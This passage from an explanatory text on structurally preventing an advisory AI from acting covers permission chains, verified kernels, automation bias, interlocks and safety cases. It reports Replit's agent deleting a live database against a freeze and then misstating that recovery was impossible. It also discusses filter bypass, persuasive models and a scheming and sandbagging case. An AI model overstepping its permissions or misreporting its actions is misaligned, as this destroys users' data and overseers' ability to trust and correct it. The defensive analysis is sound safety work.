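The freeze prohibited the agent from acting, but the agent could still change the database. Replit's agent disobeyed a correct instruction, whereas the prompt in Anthropic's misconfigured tests was wrong. The agent later attributed the deletion to panic, but its messages are weak evidence of the cause, since it also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident database entry, describes the loss as permanent,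 but according to Fortune he recovered the data manually.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate customers' development databases from those that hold live data, and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

Separating the databases can provide a structural guarantee if the live database rejects every credential the agent can obtain. If the agent can read the live database's password in a settings file, the separation adds a step to the deletion but does not prevent it. Similarly, a planning mode can provide a structural guarantee if Replit removes the agent's permissions, but not if it merely instructs the agent not to use them.

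### What a read-only account can ultimately do

Many computer systems let an account take on a *role*, a set of permissions that the account can use temporarily. An account may therefore have more authority than its own permissions give it.

Suppose the company that owns the water works runs a second adviser in a commercial cloud. It recommends a weekly dose schedule for several unstaffed pumping stations, which download the schedule every night and follow it. The schedule is therefore an actuator, and only an operator is supposed to change it. The company has two accounts and three roles:

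| Account or role | Its own permissions | Roles it may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser (account) | Read sensor data | Reporting |
| Operator (account) | Read reports, write the schedule | Reporting |
| Reporting (role) | Read sensor data, write reports | Maintenance |
| Maintenance (role) | Read and write the schedule | None |
| Audit (role) | Read access logs | None |

The Adviser account looks harmless, since its only permission is to read sensor data. To find its full authority, a reviewer draws an arrow from each account or role to every role it may assume. Let P(x) be the permissions that x has itself, and R(x) the set containing x and everything reachable from x along these arrows. The full authority of x is then

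> T(x) = the union of P(y) for all y in R(x).

She starts with the Adviser, adds Reporting because the Adviser may assume it, and adds Maintenance because Reporting may assume it. Maintenance can assume no other role, so R(Adviser) = {Adviser, Reporting, Maintenance}. The Adviser's full authority is therefore to read sensor data, write reports, and read and write the schedule. The supposedly read-only adviser can set the dose at every station. It cannot read the access logs, because no arrow leads to Audit.

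A program may have to give up one role's permissions while it uses another's. The union of its roles' permissions is still the right measure of its authority, because it can read something under one role and then write it under the next.

Removing the arrow from Adviser to Reporting makes the adviser's account read-only again. Removing only the arrow from Reporting to Maintenance would protect the schedule, but the adviser could still write reports, and the reviewer would have to find out which programs read them.

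The calculation assumes that the arrows don't change. If Reporting could edit the list of who may assume which role, the adviser could add an arrow to anything on the list. The reviewer therefore has to treat permission to change permissions as including every permission that could be granted with it. She also has to look for confused deputies, because an adviser that cannot assume a program's role may still be able to send that program a request, which the program might carry out with its own permissions.

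### Checking every request against a policy

A large company may have thousands of accounts and roles, with access policies too long to check by hand. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, developed a tool named Zelkova to analyse these policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, explains how it works.

An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova turns the policy into a logical formula about a request q. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the conditions in the statements that allow requests, and D₁, D₂ and so on are those in the statements that deny them, then

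> Policy(q) = (A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …).

The user writes a second policy, Bound(q), which allows everything she considers acceptable. An adviser's bound might allow it only to read sensor data. Zelkova then uses solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a formula, to determine whether any request satisfies Policy(q) but not Bound(q). If the solvers prove that none does, the policy stays within the bound for every possible request. Like the analysis of firewall rules, this method doesn't need to try the possibilities one by one.

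Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy lets anyone send it messages if the request comes from a source called "mytopic". A second version of the policy adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to this condition, which then requires the source to be "mytopic" only if the request specifies a source. Anyone can therefore send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. A person could easily overlook the prefix, but Zelkova identifies the second version as open to the public.

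In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99 per cent within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot handle. An inspector has to count "unknown" as a failure, because that result leaves open whether a forbidden request could succeed.

Customers can use Zelkova through IAM Access Analyzer. In June 2025, AWS added a feature to the service that shows which accounts and roles inside an organisation have access to selected storage and databases (AWS, 2025). It repeats the analysis daily. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that this internal analysis combines the policies on accounts, the policies on resources and the limits that apply to the whole organisation. Its findings depend on what the policies allow, whether or not anybody has used the access, as a structural guarantee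 requires.

The internal analysis covers only the resources that the customer selects, so it would miss an actuator that nobody had thought of, like the chlorine order at the water works. It also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 accounts and roles. A separate analysis looks for access from outside the organisation, and it can take half an hour to register a changed policy and up to a day to register changes to some organisation-wide limits. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* describes the warnings that appear when the service could not complete an analysis, so an inspector who sees no unwanted access still has to check for them.

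AWS's explanation does not cover chains of assumed roles. In the pumping-station example, a list of everyone with direct write access to the schedule would include Operator and Maintenance but not Adviser. The reviewer can work backwards from that list, checking who may assume Maintenance and then who may assume Reporting.

The result also assumes that Zelkova's formulas match the rules AWS enforces on real requests, and that the solvers are correct. An analysis of policies also cannot reveal a stolen credential. If an operator has left her key in a file that the adviser can read, the adviser can send requests as the operator, and the policy will correctly allow them.

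### A kernel with a proof

On a single computer, the operating system's kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices. An error in the kernel could let a program write where it has no permission. The seL4 kernel controls access with capabilities, much as Hardy proposed, and its developers have proved mathematically that it enforces them.

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, start from a policy, a graph that shows what authority each component may have over the others. They prove two theorems. *Integrity* means that a component can change only what the policy allows it to change. *Authority confinement* means that permissions can't spread beyond the policy while the system runs. For an adviser, integrity amounts to this:

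> If the policy gives the adviser no authority to change x, then no kernel call by the adviser changes x.

The theorem covers one call to the kernel at a time. Sewell and colleagues also prove that if two successive steps each preserve integrity, so does the pair, which extends the result to any number of calls. The proof took about ten person-months, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The result applies to the kernel's actual C code.

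Their example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. The router inside it runs Linux, which has too many millions of lines of code to verify. The theorem proves a limit on what the router can change, and nobody has to examine the Linux code to rely on it. This makes the approach attractive for a language model, whose behaviour is also hard to verify. The device also contains a small manager program that can reach every network and reconfigure the router. The theorem does not cover the manager, because it has enough authority to change what the other programs may do, so somebody has to verify its code separately.

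Suppose the water works ran its adviser and its control program on one seL4 computer. If the policy let the adviser read sensor data and send text to the screen, the theorem would guarantee that the adviser could not change the control program's memory. If the policy also let the adviser send messages to the control program, the theorem would permit those messages and the control program might act on them, so the engineer would have to withhold that permission too. She would also have to prevent the two programs from passing each other capabilities, because the theorem treats components that can do so as one.

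The proof holds only if the hardware, some 340 lines of low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code all work correctly, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. By its own count, the seL4 project has had no integrity defects in the verified code since the developers completed the proof, but it acknowledges small defects in the unverified parts, including the start-up code. Some configurations that lack the full proof, such as those that use several processor cores, have also had defects.

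The permissions also have to match the policy when the computer starts. Some configurations of seL4 include a verified program that reads a description of the intended permissions and sets them up. This gives some assurance that the deployed system matches its design, but an inspector still has to check that the description gives the adviser no authority over an actuator.

Some devices write to memory directly, without going through the main processor, and could overwrite the kernel itself. The proof also assumes that a computer has no such devices or that they work correctly, so somebody has to verify the software that drives any that are present. This matters especially for AI because large models usually run on graphics processors, which access memory this way and have large, complicated drivers. The works could avoid the problem by running the model on a separate machine and using seL4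 on the computer that receives its recommendations.

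## The operator as the remaining path to action

Suppose the water works has removed every connector, route and credential that could carry the model's output to the chlorine pump. A wrong recommendation can still raise the dose if an operator reads it, believes it and types it in. A rough estimate of how often this leads to harm has three factors:

> P(harm) = P(wrong) × P(followed | wrong) × P(not stopped | wrong and followed)

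The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that a recommendation is wrong, the second is the probability that the operator follows it if it is wrong, and the third is the probability that nothing stops the resulting dose in time.

Suppose the operators consider 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 1 in 100 is wrong. They follow half of the wrong ones, and the plant's alarms fail to stop one in five of the doses that result. P(harm) is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or about one harmful dose a year. If the model controlled the pump directly, the second factor would be 1 and the works could expect two. Removing the actuators has halved the harm from wrong advice, but the model still gives wrong advice ten times a year. (The removal also protects the pump from intruders on the model's server, which this estimate leaves out.)

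Acceptance rates do not show whether operators check the advice, so the second factor has to come from cases in which the advice was wrong. This factor also depends on the kind of error, since an operator is more likely to notice a recommended dose of 210 milligrams per litre than one of 2.6.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have measured the second factor mostly in medicine, by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that predates the current language models. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

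| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the 40 were wrong. A real product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long.

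Language models give advice in fluent text, and physicians can decide whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for half of the physicians and inserted errors in three of the six for the other half.

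According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent in the second group. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice had no errors, it was right in about 62 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong. These physicians therefore rejected or ignored much of the bad advice, but not enough to match the first group's accuracy.

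The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. Some of the gap may therefore have arisen because the group given bad advice lacked useful help, rather than because the advice misled it.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, summarises a study that gives a more direct estimate. The study concerned electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of the cases, so the second factor was about 0.25. In 10 per cent of the cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

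Following advice also has benefits. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence from medicine, aviation and defence. In one trial on chest pain, help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. In a study of clinicians from 13 American states, an accurate model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

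Those last figures allow a rough break-even calculation. If clinicians used the biased model for between 20 and 28 per cent of cases and the accurate one for the rest, the gains and losses would cancel out. Below that range, clinicians would be more accurate on average than without AI. But average accuracy is a poor guide to how severe individual errors are, and slightly better doses for several patients don't make up for a fatal dose for another.

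Doctors can also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and others only their usual resources. The trial had 50 participants, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Those with the model scored a median of 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of the potential gain.

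It is uncertain how far these results apply to daily work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases rather than live consultations. One trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely tell whether a note came from a consultation with the chatbot's help, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial did not plant errors, so it doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong assessment.

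The experiments were also short and included far more errors than a working system should produce. Stein argues that long use of a reliable system teaches people that checking is usually unnecessary. If so, an operator who sees one wrong dose in 100 may, after two years, catch a smaller share of the errors than a physician does in an hour-long test where half the cases contain errors. There is little direct evidence on this, because testing it would take years.

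### Persuasion

The discussion so far assumes that wrong advice is a mistake. But a faulty model, or one that an intruder controls, could also produce arguments for a wrong dose. The first two factors would then no longer be separate, because the model would produce the wrong advice that the operator was most likely to follow.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint since extended, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, participants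 could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and accurate claims persuaded about as well as inaccurate ones. Participants hardly noticed false claims, and the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their impression that the other side had made things up.

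This is weak evidence about professional decisions. The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics with a stranger, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. An operator at a water works has training, live readings and responsibility for the result. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, and the effect on donations disappeared. This fading is less reassuring in the case of an operator, who may act within minutes of reading the advice and will keep receiving more.

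The experiments give designers a reason to keep advice short. A tool that shows only a number and one reason from a prepared list has less room to persuade the operator than one with a chat window. It still has some, since even the restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in the world.

Explanations may not help operators spot errors. In the study from 13 states, explanations of a biased model's output did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy, which was 11.3 points below their unaided accuracy without explanations and 9.1 points below it with them.

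### From the advice to the setting

Designers have more control over the step between reading a recommendation and changing a setting. In the invented company's second advisory system, a model recommends a weekly schedule of chlorine doses for unstaffed pumping stations. Suppose the schedule covers 12 stations that each need one dose per day, or 84 doses in total. The times in the table are invented, but they show how much the designs can differ.

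| Design | What the operator does | Software path to the schedule? | Time for 84 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by hand | Checks each dose against the readings and types it in | No | 42 minutes |
| Deciding first | Works out each dose, then sees the model's and types her final choice | No | 126 minutes |
| Confirm button | Checks each dose and presses a button | Yes | 21 minutes |
| Batch approval | Looks over the schedule and presses a button once | Yes | 5 minutes |

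Typing each dose might make the operator notice a strange one, but none of the trials above compared typing with pressing a button, so that benefit is unproven. The risk of typing errors is clearer. If she mistypes one dose in 1,000, she will enter about four doses a year that the model never recommended. A range check would catch 21 typed in place of 2.1, but not 1.2. If the software lets her copy and paste the whole list, entry by hand amounts to batch approval.

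An operator who decides before seeing the model's recommendation should depend less on the model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong in physicians when a language model's explanation came first.

Deciding first takes three times as long as entry by hand in the example, and it may make people cling to their first answer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a new procedure reduces the share of wrong ones that operators follow from 50 to 30 per cent, but the share of right ones from 95 to 85 per cent. Operators then follow two fewer wrong recommendations and 99 fewer right ones. The procedure is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does at least about 50 times as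 much damage as ignoring a right one. That may well be true of a lethal drug dose, but probably not of a slightly wasteful chlorine dose.

Ideally, operators would doubt wrong advice more than right advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tried to achieve this with 72 physicians who had received AI training. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

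The result is encouraging, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light is also a second adviser. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since models trained on similar text could all make the same natural error and agree on a green light.

A confirm button saves time, but requiring the operator to check every dose before pressing it may not be enough to prevent errors. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in a flight simulator. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing, where the doctor already works inside the ordering software. In that study, erroneous alerts led to more prescribing errors overall.

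Batch approval makes checking almost impossible. In five minutes the operator has 3.6 seconds for each dose, which is hardly enough to read it and too little to compare it with the readings. She might check only the doses that the software highlights, but then she depends on it to highlight the incorrect ones. None of the studies described here seems to be a controlled trial of batch approval, so the case against it rests mainly on this arithmetic. Adding a second approver may not help much. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

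Lawton and colleagues would change what appears on the screen. In the project behind their report, clinicians held simulated consultations about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, using different versions of an AI tool. The clinicians generally preferred a version that gave facts, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending a treatment. Clear recommendations made some of them uneasy because the cases were ambiguous. Without a recommendation on the screen, the operator has nothing to copy, but wrong facts can still mislead her, and she loses the benefit of the model's choice when it would have been better than hers.

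Whichever design the works picks, it can measure the second factor by occasionally showing operators a wrong recommendation. It would have to tell them beforehand that such tests occur and block any resulting change before it reached a pump. If operators followed 4 of 20 wrong recommendations, the estimate would be 20 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. The tests may also keep operators alert. According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias more when it exposes people to deliberate failures than when it only warns them. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests as a "wild idea" that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active, though few plants would want that outside a training room.

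### Alarms and interlocks

If the operator follows a wrong recommendation, other equipment may still prevent harm. An alarm alerts people to a dangerous condition, while an *interlock* automatically blocks an action or shuts equipment down. At the water works, an interlock could stop the chlorine pump whenever free chlorine at the outlet exceeds a set limit, regardless of who chose the dose or why.

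Bye describes the same arrangement in nuclear plants, where a separate safety loop handles emergency shutdown. If this loop runs in parallel with an AI, the case for the plant's safety can rest on the conventional equipment rather than the AI. He contrasts developers who are satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time with nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million. Suppose both figures referred to single recommendations, and operators followed half of the wrong ones. To meet the one-in-a-million rate, the safety equipment could fail at most about once in every 30,000 times it was needed (0.06 × 0.5 × 1/30,000). Training operators is unlikely to reduce failures by that much.

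The third factor stays small only if the interlock doesn't fail for the same reason as the model. Suppose the works buys an interlock that misses just 1 in 100 excessive doses in tests. To save money, the works connects it to the chlorine sensor that the model also uses. If that sensor drifts and reads too low, the model recommends more chlorine, and the interlock sees nothing wrong. If one in five wrong recommendations comes from a faulty sensor, then

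> P(not stopped) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208,

which is about the one in five assumed at the start. With a separate sensor that doesn't drift at the same time, the figure falls to 0.01, and the expected number of harmful doses falls from one a year to one in 20 years. In this example a second sensor does ten times as much for safety as putting an operator between the model and the pump. The operator's control panel has the same weakness as the interlock if it shows only the reading from the faulty sensor.

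The interlock also needs a limit, and it can't catch errors below it. If the pump stops at 4 milligrams per litre, it will still deliver a dose of 2.6 instead of 2.1. A lower limit would catch more errors, but it would also stop the pump when the river needed more chlorine, and too little chlorine is dangerous too. The engineers have to set the limit where harm begins, which leaves the operator as the only check on smaller errors.

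An operator can defeat the interlock by following the model's advice. If the pump keeps stopping, the model might recommend raising the limit. If the operator has permission to raise it, one wrong recommendation can remove the protection against the next. Someone else should therefore have to approve any change to the limit, after reviewing the reasons for it without relying on the model. Preferably, the model should have no way to recommend such changes.

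Interlocks also help when the model gives no alert. Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared. An operator who expects an alert about cloudy water may stop looking at the river. A low-chlorine alarm with its own sensor would still go off if chlorine fell too low.

Many kinds of advice have no such backstop. A pharmacy system can block a dose above a fixed maximum, but it cannot undo an injection that a nurse has already given. No sensor detects that a lender has wrongly refused a loan, and the applicant may never learn that the refusal was wrong. For those decisions, the third factor is close to 1 unless somebody reviews the case or the person affected can appeal in time.

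### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Accurate advice can still do harm, which also complicates the first factor. People use some systems' predictions to decide what to do, and their decisions then change the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined this mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025).

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 cancer patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. After a year, 50 of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 80 of the others are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 50 and 80 per cent. To spare patients with a poor outlook the burden of treatment, the hospital then gives radiotherapy only to those with a predicted chance of survival above 60 per cent. But the treatment was helping the patients with fast-growing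 tumours, and only 20 of the next 100 survive without it.

| | Fast-growing: alive after a year | Slow-growing: alive after a year | Chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital used the model | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.66 |
| Afterwards | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |

The last column is a common measure of accuracy, often called the AUC. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rose from 0.66 to 0.80 because 30 more people died, all in the group for which the model had predicted worse survival. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

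In this example, checking the model's *calibration* would reveal the change, since the model predicts 50 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent now survive. But good calibration isn't enough. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes. If doctors used the model's survival predictions to save lives, those predictions would become too pessimistic.

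"Wrong" in the three-factor estimate must therefore mean that following the advice leads to a worse result than not following it. Records from before deployment cannot fully show whether it does, and later records include the effect of the advice. The hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors saw the prediction with similar patients whose doctors did not, ideally in a randomised trial, and count survivors instead of correct predictions.

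No structural guarantee helps here, because the mistake was the hospital's rule for using the prediction. The model had no access to the radiotherapy equipment or the treatment orders, and every doctor may have understood the prediction correctly.

### Who takes the blame

An advice-only design leaves the action to a person, who may be blamed for failures she had little chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

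A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how this can happen, although the car was driving itself rather than advising. Ryan, Porter and colleagues reconstruct it from the official accident report in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. A test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time, so it did not warn the safety driver soon enough. The driver was distracted and reacted too late. Uber had underestimated how much drivers come to trust such a system, and had not monitored the driver's attention. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but the driver was convicted of endangerment.

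Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to become "liability sinks" in a similar way. In their simulated consultations, clinicians and patient representatives widely agreed that the clinician would be liable if a patient was harmed. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation is liable because the decision was hers. If she rejects a recommendation and the patient suffers, she has to explain in court why she rejected it. Fear of having to do so could push her to accept advice she doubts, and so raise the second factor. Lawton and colleagues therefore want British product liability law to change before AI tools recommend treatments, so that developers can share the liability.

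Ryan and colleagues reply that engineers can work out in advance who is responsible for what, and include the result in a safety case. They draw a diagram of people, institutions and AI systems, with each one's tasks. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility:

- *role responsibility*, for the duties that come with a position;
- *causal responsibility*, for contributing to an outcome;
- *legal liability*, such as having to pay compensation;
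- *moral responsibility*, which they take to mean that others can fairly ask someone to justify what she did.

An AI system has no agency, so it can be causally but not morally responsible. Engineers ask what would happen if each task went wrong, using labels such as "late", "insufficient" or "biased", and trace who would have to answer for the consequences. If the operator would answer for most of them, even though the failures began elsewhere, the engineers can give some tasks to others before anyone gets hurt.

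Ryan and colleagues apply this to a tool that predicts complications for people with diabetes. Records of patients from deprived areas have more missing values, so the tool may be less accurate for them. A doctor cannot detect this in a ten-minute consultation. They trace the problem to the clinics that keep the records and the developers who select the training data, and add tasks to reduce it.

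Such a diagram doesn't bind a court. It could harm the operator if a company assigns her a duty she has no time to perform and later uses the document as evidence against her. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers may use a safety case after an accident to establish what went wrong. Their two examples show that the method can describe responsibility, but not that it reduces accidents or unfair blame.

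Operators should still be accountable for the checks they can make, because relieving them of all responsibility could lead to more errors. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Requiring people to comply with procedures did not have the same effect.

At the water works, the operator can compare a recommended dose with the live readings, but she cannot know that the chlorine sensor has drifted. When the engineers draw the diagram, they find that nobody was responsible for catching this, because the model's supplier assumed the works would calibrate the sensor, while the works assumed the supplier would notice any drift in the data. They assign the task to a maintenance technician, who checks the sensor every week against a laboratory sample, and add her name to the diagram.

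## Arguing the absence in a safety case

The invented water works now has lists of the programs that read its chlorine adviser's output, an analysis of the network, a record of accounts and the results of tests on the operators. To decide whether to keep using the adviser, it needs to turn this material into a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

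*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and left each operator to show how it met them, reasoning that the people who build and run a plant know best how to make it safe. Railways and offshore oil companies followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

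### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, such as "the adviser's server contains no radio". *Evidence* is a record that establishes a fact, such as an inspector's photographs of the opened server. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the argument might be that a radio needs a visible chip or card, that the inspector can recognise one, and that her photographs show every circuit board.

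People easily overlook the argument linking evidence to a claim when the two sound alike. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore separates what was measured from the useful conclusion. For example, "the software found no path in the network files" is a measurement, while "no path exists at the works" is the useful conclusion, which follows only if the files match the actual cabling.

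A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt part of a case, for example that a technician has replaced a circuit board since the inspector took her photographs. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the people writing a case list the defeaters they can think of, then refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted ones in the case so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

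### Limits in the design and limits in the model

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in them. Most of the team work at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. One of their categories is the capability-limited claim, under which a system is safe because there is something it cannot do. The limit can lie in the design or in the model itself. They list four kinds of design limit:

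- *actuation-limited*: the system cannot send commands to equipment;
- *access-limited*: it cannot reach certain networks or data;
- *tool-use limited*: it can run only approved tools;
- *modality-limited*: it handles only certain kinds of input and output, such as text.

Their example of an actuation limit is a system that "cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment". Their examples of limits in the model are a lack of certain knowledge, a lack of lasting goals, and refusals learned in training.

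The absence of connectors, routes and credentials supports an actuation limit, but not every design limit is a structural guarantee. Lee and colleagues also count refusals by a filter outside the model as design limits. An attacker can sometimes get past such a filter, as the EchoLeak researchers did in Microsoft's assistant. An inspector who reads that a system is "limited by design" therefore has to check whether the limit depends on recognising harmful output. Saying that a system has no "direct" means to act can also mislead, because other programs may act on its output. The chlorine adviser never sent a command to the purchasing department's stock program, but that program read the adviser's log and ordered chlorine accordingly.

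An *inability argument* claims that the model is too limited to do the harm even if it tried. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". For the chlorine adviser, the argument might be that the model cannot write a valid command for the plant controller. If the works relies on a missing cable instead, its argument does not depend on whether the model can write such commands.

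More training can give a model an ability it lacked, even if nobody touches the plant. The absence of any means to act survives every change to the model, but a new cable or password can end it. Lee and colleagues' example of an argument from controls covers such changes. Its claims are that the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it, that nobody will modify the system to lift those restrictions, and that nobody will steal the model. Theft would matter little for the chlorine adviser, because the stolen copy would have no connection to the pump, but it would matter a great deal if the model's knowledge were dangerous in itself.

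### The system that a claim describes

Google DeepMind has published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It tested the model on tasks meant to reveal those abilities and argued from the results that the model lacked what it would need.

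*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of this case by six people outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure but found too little description of the system to assess the claim. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", but it did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what supervision. At Google, which has about 185,000 employees, that could have meant use in a few researchers' chat windows or in the software behind Android, Chrome and Gmail.

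A model's access can matter more than its abilities. The reviewers cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when its faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident required stealth, because the software already had privileged access to the market or to customers' machines. The accidents suggest that a claim about severe harm is incomplete without a description of what the model is connected to, though they were ordinary mistakes and do not prove that a scheming model could succeed without stealth.

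The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in actual use. The case also did not rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model performs badly on purpose. It was unclear how long the conclusion would hold, because some of the underlying abilities make a product more useful, so the developer has a reason to build abilities that the case assumes are missing. The reviewers did not know whether Google DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or had written it as research. They applied the standard for an approval, which may be too strict if the case was research.

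An absence claim can be argued without testing the model's abilities, but it still depends on a description of the system. "The model cannot act" is true of any language model considered alone, because a model only produces text. The claim becomes informative when it covers the deployed system, including its server, screen, accounts, cables and users.

### A safety case for the chlorine adviser

The works starts with such a description. It covers the island of three machines behind the one-way gateway, the separate control panel where operators type doses, and an interlock with its own chlorine sensor that stops the pump at 4 milligrams per litre. The top claim is:

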